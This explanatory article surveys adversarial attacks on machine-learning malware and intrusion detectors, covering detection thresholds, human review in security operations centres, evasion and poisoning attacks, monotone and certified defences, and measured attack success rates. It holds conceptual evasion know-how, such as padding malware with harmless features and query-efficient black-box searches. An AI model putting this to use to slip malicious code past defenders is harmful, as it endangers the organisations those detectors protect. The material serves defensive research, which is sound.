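# Adversarial attacks on AI-based cyber defence products, and the limits of human review

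## How learned security products decide, and where people review them

An adversarial attack on an AI-based cyber defence product is an attempt to get malicious software or network traffic past a security tool that uses machine learning to recognise it. Older antivirus programs relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns that analysts copied from known malware. A signature fails once an attacker changes the pattern, so vendors added learned detectors, which are models trained on many malicious and harmless examples. A learned detector can flag a file that nobody has seen before. It can also miss malicious files and flag harmless ones, and an attacker who controls the file can search for changes that produce an error.

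The two most relevant kinds of product are endpoint detection and response (EDR) and network intrusion detection systems. EDR is software on a computer that records activity, blocks some of it and reports the rest to a central console. A network intrusion detection system inspects traffic and raises alerts on suspected attacks. Both usually combine learned detectors with signatures, hand-written rules and lists of known bad addresses, so only part of an "AI-based" product uses AI. In most larger organisations, a team of people reads the alerts from both.

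### From a file's arrival to a verdict

Microsoft has published a fairly detailed account of how Defender Antivirus, the product built into Windows, treats a downloaded program that no one in the user's company has used before.

The first check is static, meaning it happens before the program runs. Software on the computer reduces the file to features, which are numbers that describe its size, structure, signer and so on. Small models then score those features. Microsoft has separate models for programs, scripts, Office macros and PDF files, and they return a verdict within milliseconds. Malware often arrives compressed or scrambled, so Defender also has an emulator, which runs the code in a simulated environment and examines what unpacks.

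If the local checks are inconclusive, the computer sends a description of the file to the vendor's cloud. According to Microsoft, this description can include hashes (short fingerprints of the contents), the signer, the download address and the process that launched the file. The cloud service can often classify the file from this description alone. If it can't, it requests the file itself. By default, the computer automatically sends file types that rarely hold personal data, such as programs, and prompts the user for permission to send the rest. Larger neural networks in the cloud then analyse the full contents, and the service can also run the file in a sandbox (an isolated machine) and classify its behaviour.

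If the check is synchronous, the file stays closed until the verdict arrives. An asynchronous check lets the user open the file during the analysis, which avoids a delay but means that any malware in it can start running before the verdict.

Once the program is running, the product monitors which processes it starts, which system settings it changes and which addresses it contacts. It also scans the program's memory, where code that was scrambled on disk may be readable. The product sends suspicious sequences of behaviour to cloud models, which examine the whole tree of related processes and can compare the sequences with what Microsoft has learned from its other sensors. The product then blocks the program, raises an alert, or does nothing. If it does nothing, an EDR product may still hold a record of the activity, but someone has to search for it.

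The *Malware Protection Test* (2026) from the test laboratory AV-Comparatives measured what each stage adds. In March 2026, the laboratory ran 20 consumer products against 10,000 recent malware samples. It scanned each sample with the internet connection off, then with it on, and then launched whatever the product had missed. A sample counted as stopped if the product prevented or reversed every change the malware made.

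| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Stopped, including after launch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

On average, about 880 of the 10,000 samples got past the offline scan, 320 got past the online scan, and 21 made lasting changes to the machine. Panda's offline scan missed almost half the samples, but its later stages caught most of those. An experiment that defeats only a static model has therefore defeated one layer of a product. How useful that is to an attacker depends on whether the later layers catch the same file.

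A network sensor copies traffic, groups it into connections, and computes features such as duration, volume and the ports involved. In *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of judging the result. Signature-based systems match activity against known attacks and do poorly on new ones. Anomaly-based systems learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, so they can catch unfamiliar attacks but produce more false positives when legitimate behaviour changes. Both usually output an alert for someone to investigate.

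### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most learned detectors produce a score, which the product compares with a detection threshold to decide what action to take. A detector's detection rate is the share of examined malicious items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of examined harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

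The table gives false alarms as counts rather than rates, but they serve the same purpose. AV-Comparatives marks products down for false alarms because a product prone to them can reach a high detection rate more easily. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that security applications need very low rates of both missed attacks and false positives, and that trying to achieve both leaves models more susceptible to attack. Harmless files also vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even a tiny false positive rate can produce enough false alarms to take up an analyst's whole day.

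Many products have two thresholds. In CrowdStrike's *How to Prevent Malware Infections with Falcon Endpoint Protection*, a guide to the company's EDR product, the customer chooses one sensitivity for detection (an alert) and another for prevention (a block). In the guide's example, the customer receives alerts about slightly suspicious files, but the product blocks files automatically only when the model's confidence is very high. Detection must be at least as sensitive as prevention, so the score needed for a block can never be lower than the score needed for an alert.

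Wrongly blocking a program can do more harm than raising a false alert. The alert takes up some of an analyst's time, but the block stops a legitimate program, possibly on every computer in the company at once and during work such as payroll.

Suppose a detector scores files from 0 to 1, alerts at 0.6 and blocks at 0.95. It blocks a file that scores 0.98, lets a file that scores 0.7 run but adds an alert to a queue, and lets a file that scores 0.4 run without an alert. An attacker whose program scores 0.98 would like to get it below 0.6, but lowering it to 0.9 already helps, because the program then runs and the defence depends on how soon a person reads the alert and how they interpret it.

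One vendor's sample settings show how wide this middle band can be. The sample policy in CrowdStrike's configuration documentation, *prevention_policy_windows*, sets detection to "moderate" and prevention to the less sensitive "cautious" for the main malware models, both on the computer and in the cloud. For suspicious macros in Office files, it turns prevention off and leaves detection on. The model that looks for attackers misusing the operating system's own legitimate programs has a detection level but no prevention level. Such misuse resembles ordinary administration, so blocking it would be risky, and people judge it instead.

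### The security operations centre

Those people work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors, investigates and responds to alerts. The team may belong to the organisation or to an outside firm that serves many customers. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations. Asked what triggers a response from their SOC, 86% named alerts from endpoint security products, 78% named automated alerts from the central system that collects and correlates logs, and 77% named reports from users. Fewer (63%) named proactive hunting for threats that had raised no alert. SOCs therefore mostly investigate what a detector or an employee has already noticed.

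SOCs usually work in tiers, as Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) describe in *'Give Me Structure'*. Tier 1 analysts, who tend to be junior, see each alert first and triage it. They check whether it is relevant to the systems they protect, whether related alerts have appeared, how the affected computer has been behaving, and whether there is any sign that an attack succeeded. They close the alert if they can rule out an attack, and otherwise pass it to the more experienced analysts in tiers 2 and 3 for investigation. Many SOCs have written playbooks for common types of alert, but Kersten and colleagues found that much of the work still depends on each analyst's own background and unwritten knowledge. Some organisations Crowley surveyed use a contractor for triage, often on nights and weekends, and some SOCs now use a language model for part of it.

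A detector can be right to raise an alert that turns out to be harmless. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 SOC practitioners, who distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. In a false alarm, no security-related event took place. In a benign trigger, the alert correctly matched its rule but had a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert about an outdated version of Java is a benign trigger if the company deliberately keeps that version for an old application. A better model would not remove this alert, because the missing information is about the company.

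If an investigation confirms an intrusion, the SOC moves to containment. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) describes containment as preventing the incident from expanding, for example by quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. NIST advises organisations to consider automating some of these steps, and to also let staff choose and carry out containment by hand. The organisation's leadership may need to decide whether to shut down or rebuild a critical service, because doing so can cause as much harm as the attack.

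### Approval before an action, supervision after it

A person can review a system's action before or after it happens. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for someone to approve it. Under supervision after the fact, the system acts at once, and a person can then review the action and reverse it.

Microsoft sells both arrangements in one product. Microsoft says that an alert can start an automated investigation, which labels each piece of evidence malicious, suspicious or free of threats and identifies a remedy. The customer chooses whether remedies need approval. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, full automation carries out the remedy immediately and lets staff undo it. The strictest form of semi-automation requires approval for action on any file. Intermediate settings require it only for some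 locations, such as operating system folders, where a wrong deletion does the most damage. If nobody approves a proposed action within seven days, it expires and the product treats it as rejected, so an overworked team that never opens the queue leaves the suspicious files in place.

Microsoft recommends full automation and reports that customers who use it had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than customers on lower automation settings. This is a vendor's comparison of customers who chose their own settings, and one would expect such a gap when nobody has to approve each removal.

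Practitioners have been slower to give up the approval step. In a small survey that Alahmadi and colleagues ran before their interviews, 18 of 20 SOC practitioners agreed that detection and preliminary analysis need a human in the loop. In an undated survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, 70% of respondents said AI in their SOC can act with human approval, and 14% said it can take some remedial actions alone. An earlier example of this caution comes from the retailer Target. Before the theft of its customers' card data in 2013, a newly installed tool detected the attackers' malware and raised an alarm, which one SOC escalated and a second ignored. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues regard this choice as ordinary, because false alarms had led most SOCs to distrust any automated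 action that could interrupt business.

Approval and supervision both give a person the chance to correct something the detector has flagged, so they protect mainly against false positives. Neither has a person review files that scored below the alert threshold.

### Kinds of attack

Researchers sort attacks on learned detectors by when they happen and what the attacker knows. The definitions here follow NIST's, with one difference noted below.

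An evasion attack changes a malicious item so that a trained detector passes it but the item still works. The attacker may know the model completely, or only whether the last attempt got through. Evading a security detector is harder than altering a few pixels in a photograph to fool an image classifier, because the item has to keep working. The detector uses only the feature space, the numbers it computes from an item, but the attacker has to work in the problem space, producing a real program or real traffic that still functions.

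A poisoning attack comes earlier and corrupts the examples or labels the detector learns from. The attacker needs to know or guess where the vendor gets its training data, but does not need to have seen the finished model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, including its design and training data. Few real intruders know this much, but researchers assume it to find the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows only the detector's verdicts on the items they submit. NIST considers this the most practical kind of attack. If the product is on open sale, an attacker can often collect the verdicts privately on their own computer. Cases in between are called grey-box attacks, such as when the attacker knows which features a detector uses but not how it weighs them.

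An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence or revised in response to its verdicts. This definition is broader than NIST's, which treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case. The broader definition is more useful for security products because an intruder who alters a file after every block is also adapting, even without seeing the model.

The value of a test result depends on this last category. According to NIST, researchers in this field have repeatedly published defences that they had tested against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke them. The AV-Comparatives test used a fixed set of samples. The laboratory stopped collecting them at the start of February and ran the products in early March, and no one rewrote a blocked sample and tried again. The average of 99.79% is a good measure of protection against malware already in circulation, but it gives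 little indication of how well the products would stop an attacker who has a copy of the product and a few hours to work on it.

This leaves open how far detection falls when attackers build or revise their files and traffic to evade the detector they face, and whether analysts can catch what detectors leave uncertain. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passes its uncertain cases to security analysts. When researchers examined 4,600 of those cases, they identified 100 as adversarial examples. The detector had neither cleared nor blocked these 100 pages, so the outcome depended on the analysts reviewing them.

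## Theory: why malicious software can be made to look harmless

An evasion attack is a search problem. Write z for a malicious item that the detector flags, φ(z) for its features, s for the scoring function and τ for the detection threshold. The attacker needs a change T such that

s(φ(T(z))) < τ, and T(z) still performs the function of z.

An attacker can usually produce a great many working versions of a malicious program by adding, reordering or rewriting parts without changing what it does to the victim. To evade detection, the attacker needs only one version that the defender's product scores below its threshold for flagging malware.

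### A worked example

Suppose a detector gives each program a score of 2a + b − 0.8n and flags any that scores 2 or more. Here a is 1 if the program alters other programs' memory, and b is 1 if it arranges to start with the computer. The number of features typical of harmless software, such as common functions for drawing windows, is n. A malicious program with a = b = 1 and n = 0 scores 3. With one harmless feature added, it scores 2.2 and is still flagged. With two, it scores 1.4 and passes, although it does everything it did before.

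Training gave n a negative weight because harmless programs in the training data had more of these features. Treating these features as a sign that a file is harmless is reasonable until attackers start adding them on purpose, which takes very little effort.

### Why a change in the numbers may match no program

In this example, the attacker can add each harmless feature separately. Real detectors compute thousands of numbers, many of which depend on each other. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can often work out which changes to the numbers would lower the score most, but the resulting numbers may not describe a working program. For instance, they might describe spyware with no networking functions, which could not send data back to the attacker.

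Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out this difficulty formally in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Altered numbers are easy to turn back into a photograph, since each pixel can take any value independently. For software, there is usually no way to work back from the altered features to a program. Adding code also causes unplanned changes, because a new function call needs valid inputs and perhaps a library to supply the function. If the attacker wants to shift a program's original features, φ(z), by δ, the result is φ(z) + δ + η, where η is the effect of these unplanned changes. This effect can push the score either way, and the attacker generally can't calculate it in advance, so the practical course is to build a candidate, check its score and try again.

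Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that any real attack has to satisfy:

- Available transformations: the changes must be ones the attacker can actually make. Someone who has only the finished program, and not its source code, will find adding material much easier than removing it.
- Preserved behaviour: the changed item must still do its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run both versions through a set of tests.
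- Plausibility: the item should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Resistance to clean-up: the change must survive automatic processing before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

The plausibility constraint matters less in security products than one might expect, because analysts rarely see files that score below the alert threshold.

Two theorems relate changes in an item's features, the numbers the detector uses, to real attacks. Under the first, a real attack can exist only if some permitted change in the features also defeats the detector. Under the second, the reverse holds if the attacker can turn every permitted change in the features into a working item, which is rarely true of software. An experiment that alters only the features therefore reveals a possible weakness, and confirming it requires building a working program. The first theorem is more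 useful to a defender, because a proof that no permitted change in the features gets a malicious item past the detector also rules out real attacks, provided the defender has described the permitted changes correctly.

### Detectors that added content cannot fool

A detector is monotone if raising a feature can never lower its score. Dropping n from the example gives the monotone score 2a + b, and the malicious program scores 3 however much harmless material it contains. The general proof takes two lines:

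1. Suppose that adding content to z produces z′ and lowers no feature, so φ(z) ≤ φ(z′), and that s never falls when a feature rises.
2. If s(φ(z)) ≥ τ, then s(φ(z′)) ≥ s(φ(z)) ≥ τ, so the detector flags z′ as well.

The proof sets no limit on how much the attacker adds or how well they know the model. It depends on both assumptions in the first line, and most of the practical work concerns the assumption about features.

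*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to malware detection. The researchers examined the features of an existing detector to determine in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. An attacker can easily import an extra library but can't easily remove one that the malware uses. The reverse is true of a trusted company's digital signature, which anyone can strip from a program but few can obtain. The researchers therefore scored the absence of a trusted signature as suspicious. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part of 8 of the 13 feature categories.

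A monotone model offers no protection if an attacker can lower the values of its features. Many standard features are proportions, such as the share of a file's text made up of one character, and an attacker can lower a proportion by adding other text. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tested this on EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows programs. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. At least one attack got past an ordinary neural network for 18% of the files, and past a monotone network for 28.5%.

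Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed allowing only weights of zero or more, so that nothing in a file could count as evidence that it was harmless. This constraint has to cover every step from the file to the score. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later studies fooled such a network, which read a file's raw bytes, by appending content to the file. The *Mal2GCN* detector combines two networks, and it resisted added code only when both had non-negative weights.

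Monotone scoring also suits records of behaviour. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, each new line in a program's activity log can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, so an attacker can't offset a suspicious action with hours of ordinary activity.

### What the guarantee leaves out, and what it costs

An attacker can still evade a monotone detector by removing the behaviour it counts as suspicious. In the example, removing b lowers the score from 3 to 2, which is enough for an alert, but removing a lowers it to 1, which is not. The attacker could also keep the behaviour and rewrite it so that the detector doesn't count it. Incer and colleagues argue only that such changes take a lot of work and risk breaking the malware, and they present their method as a way to make evasion harder.

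The other problem is that the monotone detector can't use any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. A legitimate remote-support tool might have a = b = 1 and n = 4. The original detector scores it −0.2 and lets it run. The monotone detector scores it 3, the same as the malicious program, so any threshold flags both or neither. More generally, if a harmless program has every feature that a malicious one has, a monotone detector must score it at least as high. The defender can accept more false positives, or raise the threshold and miss more malware.

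Incer and colleagues measured this loss on programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, and the monotone one caught 61.9%. They then combined the two kinds of detector, flagging a file if either one did, and one such pair caught 73% at about the same false positive rate. The monotone detector in that pair caught 56% of the malware, and an attacker could not hide those files from it with the easy changes. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so an attacker could still disguise those files. For a defender who can run two models, using both seems much better than replacing the ordinary detector with the monotone one.

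Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in late 2018, when it began running monotone models alongside the ordinary ones in Defender's cloud service. It acknowledged that the monotone models caught less malware overall, but by its own count, one of them protected about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model would have blocked. Microsoft's monotone models ignore digital signatures, because attackers had impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates. Incer and colleagues had tried to limit that risk by trusting only signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their data.

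The guarantee also depends on how the models are combined. It holds if a high monotone score is enough to block a file. Microsoft feeds its models' outputs into another model, so an attacker who lowers the ordinary scores could also lower the combined score, unless the monotone score can trigger a block by itself.

### A cheaper monotone detector

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, traced part of the drawback to how neural networks combine features. A typical network gives each feature a list of numbers and adds the lists together, so a harmless feature can cancel a suspicious one. Their detector, MalSets, instead takes the largest value at each position across the lists, so adding a feature can never lower that value. A final layer with non-negative weights then turns these maximum values into a score. Only this layer needs its weights constrained, so the earlier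 part of the network can learn whatever representation works best.

MalSets can also use features that did not exist during training. Most comparable detectors use a fixed list, often of 10,000 features, and ignore everything else. MalSets passes the text of each feature, such as the name of a permission, through a general language encoder. The extra detail leaves fewer pairs of harmless and malicious apps that the detector can't tell apart. The researchers found that, with the fixed list, 32% of malicious apps could be matched with a harmless app that had all of their visible features. Without the fixed list, the figure was 3%.

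The test used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The researchers trained the detectors on the first year of apps, updated them monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the last 30 months. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. The table compares MalSets with the same network without the monotone final layer, against an attacker who knows the model fully and can add up to 100 fragments of harmless code.

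| Condition | F1 without monotone layer | F1 of MalSets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.1% | 38.4% |
| Attack, with altered apps kept out of the updates | 2.3% | 38.4% |
| Attack, with altered apps included in the updates | 30.3–36.7% | 38.4% |

The range in the last row covers two versions of the attack. None of the study's five attacks evaded MalSets, as the proof requires. They did evade the unconstrained network, but those successes may be somewhat overstated because the researchers calculated how each addition would change the features without building and running every altered app.

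The guarantee lowers F1 by almost ten points when nobody is attacking. Older monotone detectors suffered a larger relative loss in the same test, and Herzog and colleagues found that MalSets beat the best of them by 14.5 points. Still, an F1 of 38.4% is low. If precision and recall were equal, the detector would miss 61.6% of malware, and 61.6% of its alerts would be false. The guarantee covers only attacks that add features, not those that remove or disguise suspicious ones. The researchers also warn that an attacker might poison later training by planting suspicious features in harmless apps.

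### Learning which changes attackers make

Sometimes an attacker can lower one feature only by raising another. Suppose two system functions do the same job, and malware can swap the first for the second. Each swap lowers the count of the first by one and raises the count of the second by one, so a monotone detector can't safely use either count as a feature. It can safely use their sum, because the swap doesn't change it.

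Gimenez and colleagues, at the research institutes Inria in France and CISPA in Germany, built a framework called ERDALT that learns such combinations from examples. They record how each known attack changes the features, as a list of differences δ. They then train a first layer L, which only computes weighted sums, to make L(δ) zero or positive for every recorded attack. A monotone network scores the result. If an attacker applies several known changes in a row, their L(δ) values add up. This sum can't be negative, so the score can't fall.

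They also show that every robust detector has an equivalent monotone form. If no permitted change can turn a detector's verdict from malicious to harmless, the verdict itself is a feature that permitted changes never lower. Researchers looking for robust detectors can therefore consider only monotone ones, but the result does not tell them which features to use.

ERDALT's guarantee holds only if training includes every feature shift the attacker can cause and each change shifts the features in one of a fixed set of ways. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call it empirically robust and do not claim a certificate. For comparison, they hand-picked 40 features that an attacker without the source code would find hard to lower. A monotone detector using these features has a guarantee under that assumption about the attacker. The table shows AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores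 higher than a randomly chosen harmless one) and the share of the 200 malicious files that survived all eight attacks.

| Features | Detector | AUC | Survived all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| EMBER | ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER, without features that known attacks lowered | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
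| 40 hand-picked | Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |

A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, has no monotone constraint. Here it did better than ERDALT on both measures once the researchers removed the fragile features, so most of the benefit may come from choosing features well. Adversarial training, which adds attacked files to the training data, also stopped about 95% of attacks with no loss of AUC. These test results are not guarantees, however, and each attack had only 60 seconds per file. AUC also averages over all thresholds, so it is a poor measure of detection at the very low false positive rates that products need.

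### Guarantees from random deletion

Randomized smoothing protects against changes up to a certain size, rather than changes of a certain kind. The detector makes many randomly altered copies of a file, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the file can't overturn it.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, did this for malware by deleting each byte with probability p. Suppose a share μ of the copies come out as malicious, and the attacker then changes r bytes. With probability p to the power r, the random deletion removes all the changed bytes, and what remains is the same as it would have been for the original file. The malicious share can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and the verdict stands if

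μ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound covers inserted and deleted bytes. They can't compute μ exactly because there are too many possible deletions, so they estimate it from a sample of copies. The certificate then holds with a chosen level of confidence.

At p = 99.5%, even a unanimous vote protects against changes to at most 138 bytes. The median protection in the main test was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Raising p to 99.9% increased the median to 688 bytes but cut accuracy to 83.7%. The trade-off was worse on a second collection of files, where the median was 68 bytes and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9%. Certification also took on the order of a thousand classifications per file, which is a lot for a product that is supposed to give a verdict before the user notices a delay.

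A limit of this size makes more sense for photographs, where a large change would be visible, than for programs. Nobody looks at a program's bytes, and Gimenez and colleagues object that attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Huang and colleagues reply in part that small changes can matter, since 83% of the matches from one widely used set of malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Even so, four of the six published attacks they tried made changes well beyond the certified size. Smoothing made most of the attacks less successful, but it gives no guarantee against changes that large.

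Other certificates measure changes in units larger than bytes. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) treats a PDF file as a tree of objects. One of its detectors provably keeps its verdict after an attacker inserts up to 41 branches, with accuracy above 99%. This guarantee covers much bigger additions than a limit in bytes, but an attacker can still exceed it by inserting more branches.

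*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) smooths the features instead of the file. Its system makes 50 copies of a program's 2,381 features, blanks some groups of features, adds random noise to others and takes a vote across the copies. It then certifies a distance in feature space within which the verdict should not change. The certificate does not identify which working files fall within that distance. The argument also has a gap, because the formula for the distance comes from a method that adds noise to every feature, while this system adds it to only a tenth of the features it keeps.

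Giri and colleagues' experiments do not settle whether smoothing protects a detector against real files. When they rewrote malicious programs with an automated tool, the undefended detector still caught 99.80% of them and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. A clear difference appeared only when they also corrupted the features directly. With 40% of the feature groups affected, the undefended detector caught 84.14% and the smoothed one caught 99.60%. However, an attacker would still have to find working programs with those corrupted features.

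## Laboratory attacks on malware classifiers

Most learned detectors have no proof of robustness, so researchers attack them to find out how easily they fail. In a laboratory, researchers have full access to the classifier, so they can decide how much the attacker knows, attack the same files thousands of times, and change one part of a defence while keeping the rest fixed.

### Early attacks and the first defence

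In 2017, Grosse and colleagues attacked a neural network that classified Android apps by yes-or-no features, such as whether an app used a particular piece of hardware. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) explains that they calculated which change would shift the network's output furthest towards "harmless". The attack succeeded a little over 63% of the time.

Early attacks on Windows classifiers mostly altered raw bytes in parts of a file that never run, or replaced instructions with equivalent ones. In 2018, researchers released Gym-malware, a program that learned by trial and error which changes to make. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that Gym-malware evaded its target with 10% to 24% of files, only about two percentage points more than when changes were chosen at random.

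The main response was adversarial training, in which researchers attack their own detector, label the altered files as malware, add them to the training data and retrain. *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes an early experiment in which this cut the attack's success rate only from 73% to 67%. Other defences looked even less promising. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that every defence it tested, except adversarial training, worked less well on malware than on images. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) note that later versions of adversarial training did much better against the byte-level attacks. Researchers who design attacks then moved on to rewriting the paths that a program takes through its own code.

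### How attackers search for a version that passes

A gradient-guided search needs full knowledge of the model. The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes, so the attacker can use it to find the most useful changes directly. The attacker runs the search on a private copy of the model and sends nothing to the defender, so the number of steps hardly matters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) allowed 10,000 steps per app. The search produces only a list of feature values, which the attacker must still turn into a working program.

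In a query-based search, the attacker submits a file, looks at the classifier's response and revises the file. A response that includes the score is far more useful than a verdict alone, because even a small drop in the score shows that a change helped. With only a verdict, the attacker learns little about how close a failed attempt came to evading detection. Each attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

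Reinforcement learning spreads the effort of training an attack over many files. The attacking program practises on a stand-in detector, which the attacker has trained, and receives a reward each time it evades detection. It learns a policy, a set of rules for choosing the next change to a file. Practice takes a great many attempts, but the program makes only a few against the real target.

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how few queries an attack needs. Their attack adds fragments of harmless code to malicious Android apps and relies only on the target's verdicts, with at most 20 queries per app. They tested it on seven detectors and three sets of features, using the same collection of apps that Herzog and colleagues used to test MalSets. The table also shows what happened when they took apps that had fooled the stand-in and submitted them unchanged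 to the target.

| How the stand-in differed from the target | Success of learned policy | Average queries | Success of reused apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in its training files | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Different type of model | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Different features | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| Different model, features and training year | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| Average of all combinations | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

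An attacker who knows almost nothing about the detector can have a good chance of evading it in fewer than ten attempts, provided they can train a reasonable substitute model.

In a less prominent result from the same study that may matter more, McFadden and colleagues also tried choosing at random which code fragments to add and when to query. This succeeded for 59.4% of apps, about as often as two published attacks. Much of the weakness seems to be how far harmless additions can move the score, and a clever search only exploits it faster. Monotone detectors remove this weakness.

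The attack success rates here, as in most such studies, cover only malware that the detectors caught before the attack. Detectors also miss malware that has not been altered. On this collection, McFadden and colleagues report a misclassification rate of 63.8% for malware from 2022. They also calculated in advance how each code fragment would change the features, instead of building every altered app.

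### What a controlled comparison isolates

Defences are hard to compare when their detectors use different thresholds, because the detectors catch different malware, and one that catches only the most blatant files will seem hard to evade. Li and colleagues therefore set every detector to the same false positive rate and attacked only the malware that all nine had caught. That left between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the threshold. McFadden and colleagues gave every attack the same list of permitted changes, so that a weak search could not look good because of a better list. With these things equal, any remaining difference comes from the defence or the search under study.

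Testing the classifier in isolation makes the comparison fair but excludes the product's other layers, so a 90% success rate against the classifier does not show how often an intruder would get past the whole product. A well-defended classifier does not show that the product is safe either, since an attacker may find an easier way through another component. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should study attacks on whole deployed systems, not just isolated models.

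### Adversarial training in one round or many

Adversarial training tries to make the detector good at its worst case. Write θ for the numbers that training adjusts, Δ(z) for the set of altered versions of a malicious file z that still work, and L for the loss, which is large when the detector gets a file wrong. The defender wants

min over θ of the average over z of [ max over z′ in Δ(z) of L(θ, z′) ].

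The attacker solves the inner part by finding the version of z that the detector handles worst, and the defender solves the outer part by choosing θ so that even those versions do little damage.

In practice, neither part can be solved exactly. The defender runs an attack to approximate the maximum, and the attack can use only the changes that its designer included. Adversarial training can therefore fail because the search misses bad cases within Δ(z), or because Δ(z) leaves out changes that a real attacker would make.

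Retraining changes the detector, so the old worst case may no longer be the worst, which raises the question of when to stop. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared a single round of adversarial training with repeated rounds, separately for three families of Windows malware. One round cut the share of the attack's files that evaded detection from 96% to 6% for one family, from 77% to 45% for the second, and only from 96% to 90% for the third, where the attack found other changes that worked just as well.

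The researchers then attacked the retrained detector, added the new evading files to the training data and retrained again, for three to five rounds. The attack's success rate fell to zero for two families and 1.89% for the other. In the most persistent case, the attack produced 155 new evading files in each of three rounds, then abruptly stopped producing any. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall.

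These striking results come from a very small test. Each family had 250 malicious files, split between training, tuning and testing. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 50 files, so the 1.89% would be a single file. Jurečková and colleagues also report that the average number of queries per successful evasion rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure would come from that same file. More importantly, they tested the final detectors only with the attack they had trained them on. Although the experiment is good evidence that one round is not enough, it is only weak evidence that five are.

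### When a stronger attack reverses the verdict

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's evaluation shows that a defence can seem robust largely because the tests searched poorly for ways to evade it. Many Android detectors use features that are either present or absent, recorded as 1 or 0. Gradient methods come from image research, where a pixel can take any value in between, so they tend to produce fractions such as 0.7. Earlier studies rounded these fractions to the nearest whole number or at random, which often made the attack fail and the defence appear more effective than it was.

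Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead rounded the largest changes first, checking after each one whether the app now passed. They tested this with an established gradient attack on PAD-SMA, one of the strongest published defences. The attack succeeded 8.25% of the time with the best older rounding method and 36.82% with the new one.

They then used this idea to build an attack called σ-binary, which searches for the smallest number of features to change. They ran it with full knowledge of each detector on 3,104 malicious apps. Four of the defences they tested add a second model to detect altered apps. AT-rFGSM uses adversarial training with one kind of attack, and AT-MaxMA uses it with a mixture. PAD-SMA combines adversarial training with a second model. The table gives the attack's success with up to 10, up to 50 or unlimited feature changes, and the false positive rate without an attack.

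| Defence | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Second model only (four defences) | 91.2–97.5% | 100% | 100% | 4.3–10.6% |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
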